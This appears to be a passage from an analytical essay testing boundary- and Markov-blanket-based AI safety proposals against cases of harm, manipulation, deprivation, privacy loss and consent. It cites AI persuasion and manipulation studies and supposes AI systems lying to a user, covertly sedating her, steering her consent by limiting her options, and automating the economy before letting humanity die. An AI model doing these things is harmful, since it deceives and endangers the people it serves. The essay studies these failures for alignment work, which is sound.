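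Another participant in the discussion asked whether davidad was sure of his verdict even when the disease is about to violate the boundary and the cure would prevent it. This is a good objection, because *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* reports that he wants his plan to stop people dying in pandemics. An AI with that job has to distribute vaccines, but on his verdict, withholding them would pierce nobody's boundary. The two positions are consistent if stopping pandemics is a further instruction, separate from the ban on piercing, though the ban alone would then permit many deaths. The same post also includes the objection that an AI which merely follows a finite list of rules such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could still lead humanity into a dystopia.

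Researchers who work on side effects have run into the same problem. They want a robot to do its task without damaging its surroundings, so they penalise it for departures from some baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) explains how two baselines can go wrong. If the baseline is the state of the world when the robot started, the robot has a reason to prevent changes it had nothing to do with, so it might stop the woman from redecorating. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, it may undo its own good work. A robot that is rewarded for taking a vase off a conveyor belt has a reason to put the vase back afterwards, because without the robot the vase would have broken.

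*Low impact agency* (2023) adds that such a robot reverses its actions regardless of the harm this may do. Suppose the robot restarted the woman's heart on its first day. She would have died had it not acted, so killing her a year later would only bring about that outcome.

A stepwise baseline avoids this by asking at each moment what would happen if the robot did nothing from then on. The woman would go on living, so killing her counts as interference. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that doing nothing isn't always safe under either version. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) warns that the stepwise baseline may favour inaction just when safety requires the robot to act. For instance, if the robot is driving her to the hospital, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel.

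The stepwise baseline also removes the incentive to undo effects, including those the robot ought to undo. The robot should close the front door after letting in a delivery, but it shouldn't send the groceries back. According to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), whether an effect is worth undoing depends on whether it was part of the task. The right comparison therefore depends partly on what someone wanted the robot to do.

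### Harm and its defaults

Work on the definition of harm makes the role of the baseline explicit. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the idea that an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. They compare the act with a *default action*. Let y be the actual outcome, y* an outcome that might have followed the default action, and U how good an outcome is for the person. Leaving out the wider context, and assuming that U depends only on the outcome, the harm is

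Σ P(y* under the default | what actually happened) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y*.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so survival rates can't distinguish them. But treatment 1 kills no one, while half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it. With "no treatment" as the default, the expected harm is therefore 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

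Because of the max, the formula counts only changes for the worse, so it no longer treats curing the woman's deafness as equivalent to killing her. But it requires the function U, which represents her preferences, and Critch hoped to do without preferences at this level.

The default action matters as much as U does. Suppose a patient goes untreated and dies. If a doctor withheld treatment 1 against clinical guidelines, Richens and colleagues would take treatment 1 as the default, and the formula gives a harm of 0.6, the chance that it would have saved him. If a passing stranger did nothing for the same patient, the default is no treatment and the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the default. They think it is part of the question being asked, just as "Is this drug effective?" means little until one says what the drug is being compared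 with. That seems reasonable when a doctor and a researcher are discussing a trial, but the robot with the insulin needs a way to determine whether its default should be like the doctor's or the stranger's.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead use a *default utility*, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level when an alternative would have caused a better one. Under their definition, an event can cause an outcome that would have happened without it, because we can hold some of the actual facts fixed while imagining the event away.

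This definition helps with the wall cases. Suppose a burglar was going to encase the woman's house but goes home when he sees that the robot has already done it. If we only compare what happened with what would have happened without the robot, the robot made no difference, because she would have been walled in anyway. But if we hold fixed that the burglar built nothing and take away the robot's wall, she is free, so the robot caused her imprisonment. If two walls are both standing, the definition counts them together as a cause and each as part of that cause, but neither as a cause by itself. We could add this idea to Davidad's definition. Richens and colleagues get the same result for the burglar by a different method, which ignores any effect the robot's act had through his decision.

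The two groups disagree about when to hold facts fixed. Richens and colleagues object that the permissive notion implies harm where there is none. In their example, an officer doesn't try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a different sharpshooter would have killed him. If we hold fixed that the other sharpshooter didn't fire, the officer's inaction counts as a cause of death, so the rival account implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. Beckers and colleagues object that, on Richens and colleagues' account, a default action can never be harmful, even when a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues answer that the default needn't be the approved action, and that here one should compare with no treatment.

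The verdict can also depend on which alternatives are considered. In a case that Beckers and colleagues discuss, a self-driving car steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its passenger, Bob. Doing nothing would have injured him much more, so if that was the only other option, the manufacturer can say that the car was justified. Bob claims that he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If the model includes that option, the car harmed him and the manufacturer can no longer defend it this way. The robot's makers could similarly reduce the harm attributed to it by giving it fewer options.

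### Boundaries as the source of the default

Lakin has suggested that boundaries could supply the default that Richens and colleagues leave open. His premise is that it is unworkable to rely on forcing people to do things they haven't agreed to. Alice can't control Bob, so by default she minds her own business. People then make a limited number of agreements on top of this default. A doctor who has agreed to treat patients harms them if he doesn't turn up, but a passing farmer has made no such agreement. Lakin also counts some countries' laws obliging people to rescue strangers as agreements, because people accept them by living there. He thinks the default of individual sovereignty could be stated in terms of Markov blankets.

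This gives sensible answers in many cases. The robot would have to deliver the insulin if its makers or owner had promised it would, and it wouldn't owe any to the man next door. But in these cases the promise determines the answer, and a promise is not a pattern of conditional independence. Two robots could have identical causal relations to the woman while only one had agreed to look after her. Agreement by residence is also agreement only in a very loose sense, and a baby has made no agreement with the parents who are supposed to feed it.

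The premise is also weakest in the case that matters most for AI safety. People of roughly equal strength may well be unable to rely on forcing one another, but a sufficiently capable AI might be able to control Bob quite reliably. Concluding that the AI should still leave Bob alone requires the claim that he is entitled to run his own life, not merely that others would find it impractical to run it for him.

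### Typical functioning and operating conditions

Davidad could avoid many of these choices if the closed model already described how a person ought to be able to function. His answers rely on two phrases that might provide this description: "typical", as in the typical ability to walk to a nearby street, and "operating conditions", the range of states of the boundary within which the closed model is supposed to work. He says that giving someone free food she would have bought anyway probably isn't a violation, as long as the food is within operating conditions and she has the typical amount of control over whether to accept it. He explains "within operating conditions" as "not out-of-distribution", which is a statistical test that food passes if it resembles what people usually encounter.

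On a purely statistical reading, people have less protection from harms that are common. In a town where families stop their elderly relatives from going out, so that only one attempt in twenty succeeds, a closed model fitted to the town gives the woman a 0.05 chance of reaching the street. If the robot then encases her house, each failure adds about 0.07 bits to the model's loss instead of 4.3. Similarly, water from lead pipes would be within operating conditions in a town where all the pipes are lead. Conversely, a first trip in a hot-air balloon is far outside what most people encounter, but there is usually nothing wrong with it.

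Fitting the model to a wider population also requires choosing which population to use. The woman's chance of reaching the street differs between humans in general, women in their eighties, and people who use a wheelchair in a building without a lift. If the model uses the last group, a wall around the building counts as very little interference. The statistics are correct for each group, but they don't determine which group should set the standard for her.

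Engineers use "operating conditions" differently, to mean the range in which a machine is supposed to work. A badly installed pump may never run within that range. Medicine has a similar notion for organs. Kidneys are for filtering blood, even on a ward where every patient's kidneys have failed. The robot might be able to use this kind of standard for much of what goes on in the woman's body, since it is neither a claim about how often something happens nor a moral claim. The standard is less helpful for deciding how far from her front door she should be able to go.

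Beckers and colleagues switch between a statistical standard and a normative one in neighbouring examples. Batman doesn't harm Robin by keeping a set of golf clubs he might have given him, because nothing suggests that Robin is "entitled to expect" them. He does harm an American waiter by not leaving a tip, partly because the waiter "almost always" gets one. The two standards often give the same result, since people come to feel entitled to what they regularly receive. They give different results in the town where nobody lets old people out, because the woman there never gets to the street but most of us would say that she is entitled to.

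A participant in the discussion of membranes and safety conjectured that any condition on the membrane that doesn't refer to what is inside will be either too weak to prevent damage or so strict that the condition itself does damage. Operating conditions for the boundary are one such condition. Food containing peanuts is well within what people usually eat, but whether it is safe for the woman depends on her immune system. Another participant, asked about the concrete house, said the answer depends on how much of the law one includes in the membrane, and no longer wanted to treat piercing as necessarily objective.

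The normative reading gives better answers for the town. Under it, the closed model would describe where the woman could go if everyone respected her freedom of movement, and the 0.95 would stay the same no matter how many families kept their elderly relatives indoors. Bits would still measure how far her actual situation departs from the model. But observers who disagreed about how much freedom she ought to have would build different closed models, and they couldn't settle the disagreement by counting.

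## Harm through the senses and through the surroundings

Suppose everyone agreed on how freely the elderly woman should be able to move, so that the robot had a single closed model to respect. The robot could still seriously harm her without using any arrow that the model forbids. For example, it could falsely tell her that her daughter no longer wants to see her. She believes it, stops answering the telephone and changes her will. Because the words reach her mind through her ears, her boundary still screens her off perfectly.

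Infiltration counts only influence that bypasses her perceptions. The lie becomes one of her perceptions when she hears it, so infiltration is zero here. Screening off is a condition on the route that influence takes, as *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency* (2024), a paper on the free energy principle, also explains. A warning about a gas leak takes the same route as the lie, so its infiltration is zero too.

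Her decision rule doesn't fail either. She believes what the robot tells her, as a rule describing a trusting woman predicts.

Measuring how much her perceptions reveal about the world can also fail to detect lies. In the kettle example, her ear registered the kettle's state correctly nine times in ten, which gave 0.53 bits about the kettle, and her belief about it was wrong 18% of the time. Suppose the robot now muffles the kettle whenever it whistles and plays a recording of a whistle whenever it doesn't, so that her ear always registers the opposite of the truth. Her ear then gives a full bit about the kettle, more than it did before the deception, because anyone who knew the trick could work out the kettle's state from her ear without error. She doesn't know the trick, so she is wrong 90% of the time. To call the recording a deception, we have to know what she takes a whistle to mean.

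Critch does want to rule such things out. In a passage on correcting AI systems, reprinted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, he says that an AI must not mess with a human's perceptions, actions or thoughts in a way that diminishes her autonomy to decide on corrections. But his measure doesn't limit what the environment may do to her perceptions, so excluding the lie depends entirely on the words about autonomy.

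The same difficulty arises for bodies. A participant in the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* pointed out that viruses generally don't break through a cell's membrane, because the cell lets them in. The participant couldn't say how this differs from taking in nutrients without mentioning what the cell prefers. The sedative in the woman's tea is a similar case. If her mouth and gut belong to her passive boundary, the sedative takes a permitted route and doesn't infiltrate her. If they don't, every meal does. (Davidad could still exclude some sedatives as outside the boundary's operating conditions.)

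### Speech and advertising

Vladimir Nesov, who has often written about boundaries in comments, stated the general objection in terms of computer security. An attack surface is the set of places where a system accepts input, and a side channel is a route its designers overlooked. Commenting on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets*, he wrote that assurance that you can be hijacked only through the attack surface "doesn't help very much". Zero infiltration is this kind of assurance, since it closes the side channels but leaves the attack surface open. Lakin agreed and hoped that his own later proposal would address the problem.

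Nesov's low-level solution is to live inside a sealed computation that contains only safe things, possibly until one is ready for input. He later added that if a superintelligence runs the surroundings and doesn't filter one's input, the only responsible course might be to go completely blind for a very long time, because humans don't understand their own minds well enough to rule out weaknesses. Independence by itself also offers no remedy except cutting off all input, since the woman can't see or hear if nothing outside may influence her even through her senses. Nesov thinks that even then, someone could be harmed by her own reasoning if she built a model of a hostile environment so detailed that it took over her thinking.

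Davidad's answers about particular cases are more lenient. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce a boundary, even if it distracts someone. He sees no fundamental difference between sound and contact, and would count a sound as piercing only if it did damage or exceeded the boundary's operating conditions. If you offer a person a bad trade, knowing she will accept it because of an advertisement she has just seen, he says this is "definitely not" piercing, since you are exploiting tendencies that nobody has corrupted. If you showed her the advertisement yourself, he says "maybe". He doesn't count an advertisement that works in the usual way as piercing, because the model of typical human interaction already includes its effect.

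He says the advertising people are used to is already pretty bad, and he calls this case "a weak point" of the concept. The concept also allows two companies to divide the work, with one running familiar advertisements and the other waiting to offer the bad trade.

He suggests two remedies. One is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. Isolated AI supervisors of about human ability would examine each action such a system proposed and reject any they could meaningfully interpret as a message. The other is to add a criterion for deception, such as one by a writer called Mariven. Applying it would require modelling human mental states as beliefs about the world, which he says is certainly not entirely accurate. He asks for more proposals.

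Another participant thought that if someone's actions distract you, you should usually become less distractible instead of blaming them, because people who can set their boundaries just by announcing them can use this to extort things from others. The participant made an exception for cases where society has agreed whom to blame, such as blowing an air horn in someone's ear. This is sensible advice for dealing with a talkative neighbour, but whether it helps against an AI depends on how persuasive AI systems are and how well people can resist them.

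### How persuasive AI systems are

The strongest evidence so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy on a scale of 0 to 100, chatted by text with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

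The AI systems moved opinion about 13 points further than the control conversation did, compared with 4.7 points for members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. The debaters moved opinion less than the AI even though they had helped to choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Debaters who came back after practising against the AI moved it 9.7 points further than the control. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person over the control group, and canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity raised them by about 7 pence.

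The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to the length and speed of the debaters' messages, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also bad at spotting falsehoods. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate.

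The effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though it was still detectable and the human persuaders' effect wasn't. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, so someone the woman knows and trusts might do better than the AI. But a household robot would presumably talk to her every day, and she might come to know and trust it. Nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain the effect.

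Persuading someone does not necessarily harm her, and some of the models were more accurate than the human persuaders. A commercial experiment comes closer to davidad's doubtful case. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22.3% of the people in the chatbot group reported noticing any bias.

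Warning people and labelling the sponsored books reduced the figure only to 55.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. This is a problem for a criterion based on deception, because people in the labelled group weren't deceived about the sponsorship, and most still chose a sponsored book. They weren't obviously worse off, either. When Salvi and colleagues offered people a dollar for their book, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbots were about as likely as the others to keep it, and most of those who kept it still wanted it after learning about the sponsorship.

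Modelling people as sets of beliefs is also limited because an AI can change what someone does without giving her a false belief, or even a new one. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge people to sign real petitions, which raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points in the second of two experiments. Across models and strategies, the effect on people's opinion of a petition had no detectable correlation with the effect on whether they signed it. Supplying information about the issue changed opinions the most and produced the fewest extra signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

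### Deprivation

When asked whether destroying all of someone's food sources without touching her would be piercing, davidad answered "Almost surely not." Measuring infiltration leads to the same conclusion. If a robot burns down the warehouse that holds a woman's food, her hunger tomorrow depends on the state of her body today and on what she eats. An onlooker who knows both can't predict her hunger any better by learning about the fire, so the fire doesn't count as infiltration, even though she starves.

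This verdict is hard to reconcile with davidad's view that encasing the house in concrete probably was piercing. People can typically get dinner, just as they can typically reach the street. The closed model could therefore also give the woman a 0.95 chance of eating when she is hungry, and burning the warehouse would then make the model fail just as badly. The model's makers again have to decide which abilities to include in it.

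A reader of Lakin's compilation described a larger version, in which an AI automates the entire economy, waits until humans have lost the ability to run a civilisation themselves, then stops maintaining the machines and lets people die. The AI has killed everyone without violating anyone's boundaries. Lakin replied that if the AI had promised to support humans under an agreement, breaking the agreement would be theft, and so a violation. That reply doesn't cover an AI that made no such promise and simply sold food more cheaply than any farmer could, until there were no farmers left.

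Deprivation doesn't require a plan, either. Another participant in the discussion of membranes and safety mentioned an AI that makes food unaffordable as a distant consequence of its actions, and a billion systems that each release a little toxic gas and together make the planet uninhabitable. Testing each system's actions separately would reveal almost no harm.

Critch's fuller definition addresses this sort of harm by requiring the environment to stay hospitable enough for the living system to survive in it. But this requirement is separate from conditional independence, since an environment that influences the woman only through the proper channels can still contain nothing for her to eat.

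### Harm that she never learns about

In another case from the same discussion, an AI protects Steve by enforcing his membrane, and Bob wants to hurt him. Bob remembers Steve well enough to know what sort of minds he would care about, so Bob creates such minds, makes them suffer, and never tells Steve. Nothing reaches Steve, so there is no infiltration. Bob also doesn't need any information from inside Steve's membrane, because he relies on memories from before the AI existed.

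One reply is that the created minds have boundaries too. If they are moral patients, the AI ought to protect them for their own sake, and the same goes for the woman's sister if the robot attacks her in secret. This solves much of the problem, but it fails if Bob hurts the minds by deceiving or starving them, because those acts don't pierce their boundaries any more than they would pierce Steve's. It also leaves out any complaint Steve himself might have. Suppose the robot burns the letters that the woman's late husband wrote to her and puts perfect copies in the drawer. Letters aren't moral patients, and she will never know. Philosophers disagree about whether something that never affects a person's experience can harm her, but she would surely object if asked beforehand, and conditional independence can't account for that objection.

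Killing someone's family had also come up as a way to harm a person without piercing her membrane, and one participant took a harder line on it. The participant wrote that it would probably hurt most people emotionally, but that this depends on their interpretations and emotional beliefs, which are flexible in principle. Grief does depend on what the bereaved person believes, but it is strange to treat her attachment to her family as what ought to change.

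The commenter who described Bob doubted that closing such gaps one by one would protect Steve from a clever AI that already wanted to hurt him, because the AI could think of methods that no human would.

### Privacy lost by inference

A scanner that reads the woman's brain would count as exfiltration, which Lakin likens to a loss of privacy. In his post on Markov blankets, he contrasts mind-reading with the ordinary case, in which a person expresses herself through words and actions that others read.

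Careful observation of a person's words and actions can reveal as much as a scanner. Suppose there is an even chance that the woman's memory is failing, and she would rather nobody knew. She repeats a question on 60% of days if it is failing and on 40% if it is not, independently from day to day. One day's observation gives the robot only 0.03 bits about her memory. But if the robot observes her for 101 days and guesses that her memory is failing when she repeats a question on more than half of them, it will be right about 98% of the time. Exfiltration is zero on each of those days, because everything the robot learned came through her speech, which belongs to her active boundary.

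Lakin seems aware of the worry, since he notes that someone who thought others were close to predicting her well, and didn't want that, would probably take evasive action. But it is hard to see what the woman could do except stop talking. An AI might model someone so well that it stopped treating her as a player in the game, which is why davidad considered an injunction against excluding people. It could model the woman that well from her public behaviour alone.

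Conditional independence can do better here if we apply it to different variables. Let R be the robot's records, M the state of her memory, and D whatever she has chosen to tell the robot. We could then require

I(R; M | D) = 0,

so that the records reveal nothing about her memory beyond what she has disclosed. The robot would break this rule by keeping a tally of repeated questions. The rule has a cost, since a robot that must not infer anything about her health may fail to notice that she is having a stroke, and somebody has to decide which facts should take the place of M. But once someone has made that decision, the independence condition expresses the rule exactly.

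### Widening the boundary

Drawing the boundary further out is one way to deal with several of these cases. Lakin suggests that it may be possible to formalise the boundaries of physical property, and a participant thought that this could cover destroyed food sources. An objection in the same thread was that most people's food sources belong to a farmer. Burning the farmer's field would then wrong the farmer but not the woman who starves as a result.

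A person's Markov blanket can extend beyond the skin. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* uses Markov blankets to locate the boundary of a mind and concludes that this boundary is nested and sometimes includes items in the environment. A diary that the woman consults all day might qualify. But independence relations don't determine what she owns. For example, two identical, unopened diaries may lie on her table, only one of which is hers. Once law or custom has determined which one, the robot can use a blanket to monitor what happens to it.

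Relationships are more promising in one respect, because people who deal with each other a lot do share information. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) suggests that social groups could have blankets that regulate how the group behaves. In the discussion of membranes and safety, a participant argued that friendships, families and cities each have a membrane, which their members defend to differing degrees. The participant also compared losing an internet connection to having a stretched membrane cut. On this view, a robot that isolates the woman from her sister damages something with a boundary, even if it touches neither of them. But we can't tell from the boundary around the pair how much contact they ought to have, and both might want less.

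Widening the membrane also lets a neighbour claim the whole street. A sceptic in that discussion imagined someone whose membrane is an entire American state, which other people would have to pierce constantly to get to work. The sceptic concluded that the framework would then reduce to some kind of implied consent, and the membrane would add nothing. Even a moderate widening doesn't address the lie about her daughter, which still enters through her ears.

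### Goals for water and air

Davidad's plan consists mostly of prohibitions, many of them expressed in terms of violations of Markov blankets. To address deprivation, he adds a few constructive goals, naming clean water, sustenance and a hospitable atmosphere.

These goals don't rest on conditional independence. A limit on lead in drinking water, for example, is a claim about the water, and it comes from toxicology. Measuring lead is also much easier than finding the boundary of a person. The goals must concern what reaches people, not just what exists, or full warehouses would satisfy them while nobody could afford to eat. If the goals stay in force, they also cover the automated economy, because the AI can't keep people supplied with water if it stops maintaining the pumps.

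The boundary is still useful here because it limits how the robot can pursue its goals. Without it, a robot with the goal of keeping the woman fed could put a tube down her throat when she isn't hungry. But constructive goals don't help with manipulation, secret harm or inference, and a list of goals long enough to cover these would begin to resemble the full account of human values that the proposal was meant to avoid.

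### Restricting what the robot may say

Davidad's ban on communication looks closest to the original idea, since it would cut a channel altogether. A strict version would require the woman's perceptions to be independent of anything the AI does. A robot that brings her tea can't meet that condition, because she sees the tea. So he has the supervisors look for messages instead, and what counts as a message depends on what she would understand by it. The ban would protect her from the lie about her daughter, but it would also stop a superhuman system from telling her that the house is on fire.

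A ban on manipulation would let the robot speak. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, whereas rational persuasion gives her facts and reasons that she can examine. They consider manipulation harmful in itself, even when it leads to no bad outcome.

We could try to express their definition as another screening-off condition, this time within the mind. We would treat the woman's deliberation as a boundary and require that a message affect her choice only through it. Someone who knew how she had deliberated could then predict her choice no better by also knowing the message. This condition would rule out a jingle that makes her reach for a product without thinking, but not the lie, because she may reason impeccably from the premise that her daughter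 doesn't want to see her. Someone would also have to specify which of her mental processes count as deliberation, and whether trusting a kind voice is one of them.

In practice a filter would have to look for signs of manipulation in the text. Akbulut and colleagues tested a Google model on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, giving it a hidden goal in conversations about public policy, investments or food supplements. One version had instructions to use manipulative techniques, and the other had instructions not to deceive. In the policy conversations, an automated judge found cues such as appeals to fear or guilt in 30.3% of the first version's responses and 8.8% of the second's. On three of the four measures in that domain, both versions influenced people more than one-sided information cards did, and the two versions did not differ significantly. A filter that turned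 the first version into the second would have removed most of the visible manipulation with no detectable effect on how many people changed their minds.

A filter that works in one setting may also fail in another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that models have no stable tendency to manipulate. When a task encourages a model to misrepresent what it will do, manipulation depends most on the rewards for it and the user's tolerance of it. When a task encourages the model to distort facts, manipulation depends most on how difficult the distortion is.

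Limiting how much an AI says is easier than judging its content. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to the debaters' pace, its advantage over them disappeared, although it still moved opinion by nearly ten points. A limit on how much the robot may tell the woman in an hour is a limit on channel capacity, which engineers can state in bits and check without reading the messages. Channel capacity, like infiltration, is a concept from information theory, but limiting it restricts the route that infiltration leaves free. The limit would also slow good advice as much as lies.

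## Consent and crossings that do no wrong

A surgeon removing a tumour and an attacker may make the same cut, but only the surgeon's patient has agreed to it. If the robot is to let the surgeon work and stop the attacker using only statistics, some statistical difference has to correspond to that agreement.

Infiltration doesn't provide one, since both blades act directly on the viscera and advance warning lowers the figure for either.

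It is more promising to compare what a person did beforehand with what happens to her afterwards, but the strength of the link between them doesn't show whether she was wronged. Let S be whether she signs a form and C whether someone cuts her, and suppose that half of all people sign. If a surgeon operates on exactly those who have signed, C always matches S, and the signature gives 1 bit of information about the cut. If an attacker has never seen the form, the signature gives 0 bits. But it also gives 1 bit if a gangster demands a signature and cuts exactly those who refuse, because C is then always the opposite of S. And it gives 0 bits if a surgeon operates only on unconscious crash victims, none of whom can sign. The robot could notice that the first surgeon cuts those who signed and the gangster cuts those who didn't, but it would still have to know what the form was for, because a signature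 on a form refusing treatment means the reverse.

### Acting in accordance with a decision rule

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch argues that crossing another's boundary is not a violation if the crossing follows the other's decision rule. In his example, two paramecia, Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA. Alex does this in a way that lets Bailey's decision rule keep operating and lead Bailey to open up too.

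"In accordance with" presumably means that Bailey's own rule produced the opening and still describes Bailey afterwards. It can't mean that the rule predicted the result perfectly, because Bailey's next inner state depends on which DNA Alex had. The rule can't take that into account, so it will have some description error at that step.

On this reading, the surgeon's blade differs from the attacker's, as it should. The patient's rule led her to sign the consent form, and after recovering she goes on much as before. The victim's rule led him to pull his arm away, but the attacker held it still. This improves on counting bits because it considers what the person's own decision-making produced.

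But a decision rule only predicts behaviour, and people behave predictably under threat too. Suppose a man with a knife orders the woman to hold out her arm for an injection, and she does. She responded to what she saw and heard as her rule predicts, and if the injection is harmless, the same rule will still predict her behaviour tomorrow. By the paramecium test, he hasn't violated her boundary.

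Davidad would like something more complete, which he calls "boundary protocols". His standard example of why they are necessary, in *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, is a patient who consents to a surgeon's blade to have a cancerous tumour removed. Without boundary protocols, neither patient nor surgeon could stop an overzealous protector of boundaries from blocking the blade. Davidad says that Critch's full vision of such protocols would be strictly superior to his own vision of boundaries if it worked out, but that he doesn't yet see how to fill in the mathematical details. He hoped Critch could suggest how, perhaps with help from others at a workshop. Critch had conjectured that standard protocols for respecting boundaries tend to emerge in colonies of living systems. That might explain why people knock on doors, but a robot couldn't use it to work out the protocol for surgery.

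A reader of Critch's post objected to treating opened boundaries as a special case. The reader argued that boundaries coordinate people so effectively that we come to see them as ends in themselves and grow lonely, like drivers so used to their cars that they never get out. The reader would start instead by asking which boundaries suit people's situation and goals. Two people locked in a tiny closet, for example, can't keep personal space but still need some way to get along. The objection seems apt for a robot that helps an elderly woman wash and dress, because touching her is most of its job.

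### Four harder cases

Many viruses get into a cell by attaching to receptors on its surface. In the discussion under *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”*, the participant who compared viruses with nutrients remarked that cells let viruses in "against their better judgement". Critch's test can separate many viruses from nutrients without referring to preferences. In both cases the cell's own rule opens the membrane. But a virus then uses the cell's machinery to make more viruses, often until the cell dies, so the rule soon stops describing what the cell does, whereas it still describes a cell that has taken in sugar.

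The same test gives the wrong answer when someone asks for a change that would end her old rule. A reader of the dialogue with davidad asked whether euthanasia would always violate a boundary if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Under this test it would, however clearly and often the person had requested it. The test also counts a virus that lies dormant for years as no violation, at least until it becomes active.

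Manipulation is harder to detect, because it can leave the decision rule intact. Suppose the robot's makers have instructed it to get the woman to take a sedative every evening. It asks her whether she would like it at eight or at nine, and she says nine. The question reached her through her ears, her own rule produced the answer, and the robot now has a record of her choice. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which builds a formal model of authorisation, warns that a recorded authorisation doesn't by itself show that the person had the relevant information, was competent, acted without coercion, could revoke it or had acceptable options. An AI model could limit the available responses before asking for a preference, as this robot did by leaving out "not at all". AI systems are already persuasive enough that a robot that needs someone's consent will often be able to obtain it.

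An unconscious patient can't say yes or no. Her decision rule predicts that she will lie still whatever anyone does, so it doesn't distinguish a surgeon who stops her bleeding from a thief who takes her kidney. We could instead ask what she would decide under that rule if she were awake and each of them explained what they were about to do. She would presumably agree to the surgery and refuse the theft.

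This is roughly what relatives and doctors do when they try to work out what a patient would have wanted. But the same method can also be applied to people who are awake. If the robot is 99% sure that the woman would agree to a haircut, it should still ask her before cutting her hair. A decision rule doesn't specify when the robot may act on a prediction instead of asking.

Finally, people change their minds. Suppose the woman agrees on Monday to an operation on Thursday, then tells the robot on Wednesday that she no longer wants it. The decision rule handles this well because it works from her present state, so Monday's yes stops counting once that state produces a no. But people sometimes want an earlier decision to bind them. She might tell the robot on Monday not to bring her whisky on Thursday, whatever she says by then. Her rule produces both Monday's instruction and Thursday's request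 but doesn't determine which the robot should follow.

Some crossings also can't be stopped halfway. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) classes a surgical incision as irreversible and proposes that a robot get fresh consent directly from a human before any irreversible act. That check would catch the woman's change of mind on Wednesday. But if she withdrew consent during an operation under local anaesthetic, the surgeon would still have to close the wound, which means touching her after she has said no.

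### What makes consent valid

Doctors and researchers deal with such cases by attaching conditions to consent. Under the Belmont Report, which Critch cites, research subjects should receive adequate information, understand it and agree voluntarily. Medical ethics also requires capacity, which means the patient must be able at the time to weigh the decision and communicate it. European data protection law, as Haklidir summarises it, requires consent that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and lets people withdraw it at any time. The law also accepts grounds other than consent, such as someone's vital interests, so it can accommodate an unconscious patient.

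People can sign a consent form without meeting the conditions for valid consent. Haklidir cites work on an "illusion of informed consent" in factories, where workers may formally agree to work alongside robots without understanding what that involves. Haklidir also notes that meaningful consent is hard to obtain in dementia care. This problem might arise every day when a robot looks after a woman whose memory is failing.

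Conditional independence can help a little with consent. Let W be whether a patient, on reflection, wants an operation, and suppose half of patients do. When a doctor asks them plainly, 95% of those who want it say yes, and so do 5% of those who don't. The answer then gives 0.71 bits of information about W. Suppose a very persuasive robot asks instead, and 99% of those who want the operation say yes, as do 95% of those who don't. The answer then gives only about 0.01 bits, so it is nearly independent of what the patient wants. A hospital that measured this would have good reason to stop letting the robot ask for consent.

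The measure has gaps. It is zero when every patient wants the operation, even if all of them consent properly. If the robot talks patients into wanting the operation before a doctor asks them plainly, their answers may still give plenty of information about W. The hospital also has to know W for at least a sample of patients to calculate the measure, but W is a preference, which the hospital can't observe directly.

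### Whether preferences come back

Critch wanted to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, and relying on consent undermines that aim less than it might seem to. Consent is an act, and it can differ from what a person wants. A woman may agree to a vaccination that she dreads, or long for an operation that she hasn't yet agreed to. Other people can usually observe whether she said yes without knowing how she ranks everything else in her life, so a robot that respects her consent needs to know much less about her than one that tries to satisfy all her preferences. Critch also leaves room for preferences, since he calls the preservation of boundaries "a special kind of preference".

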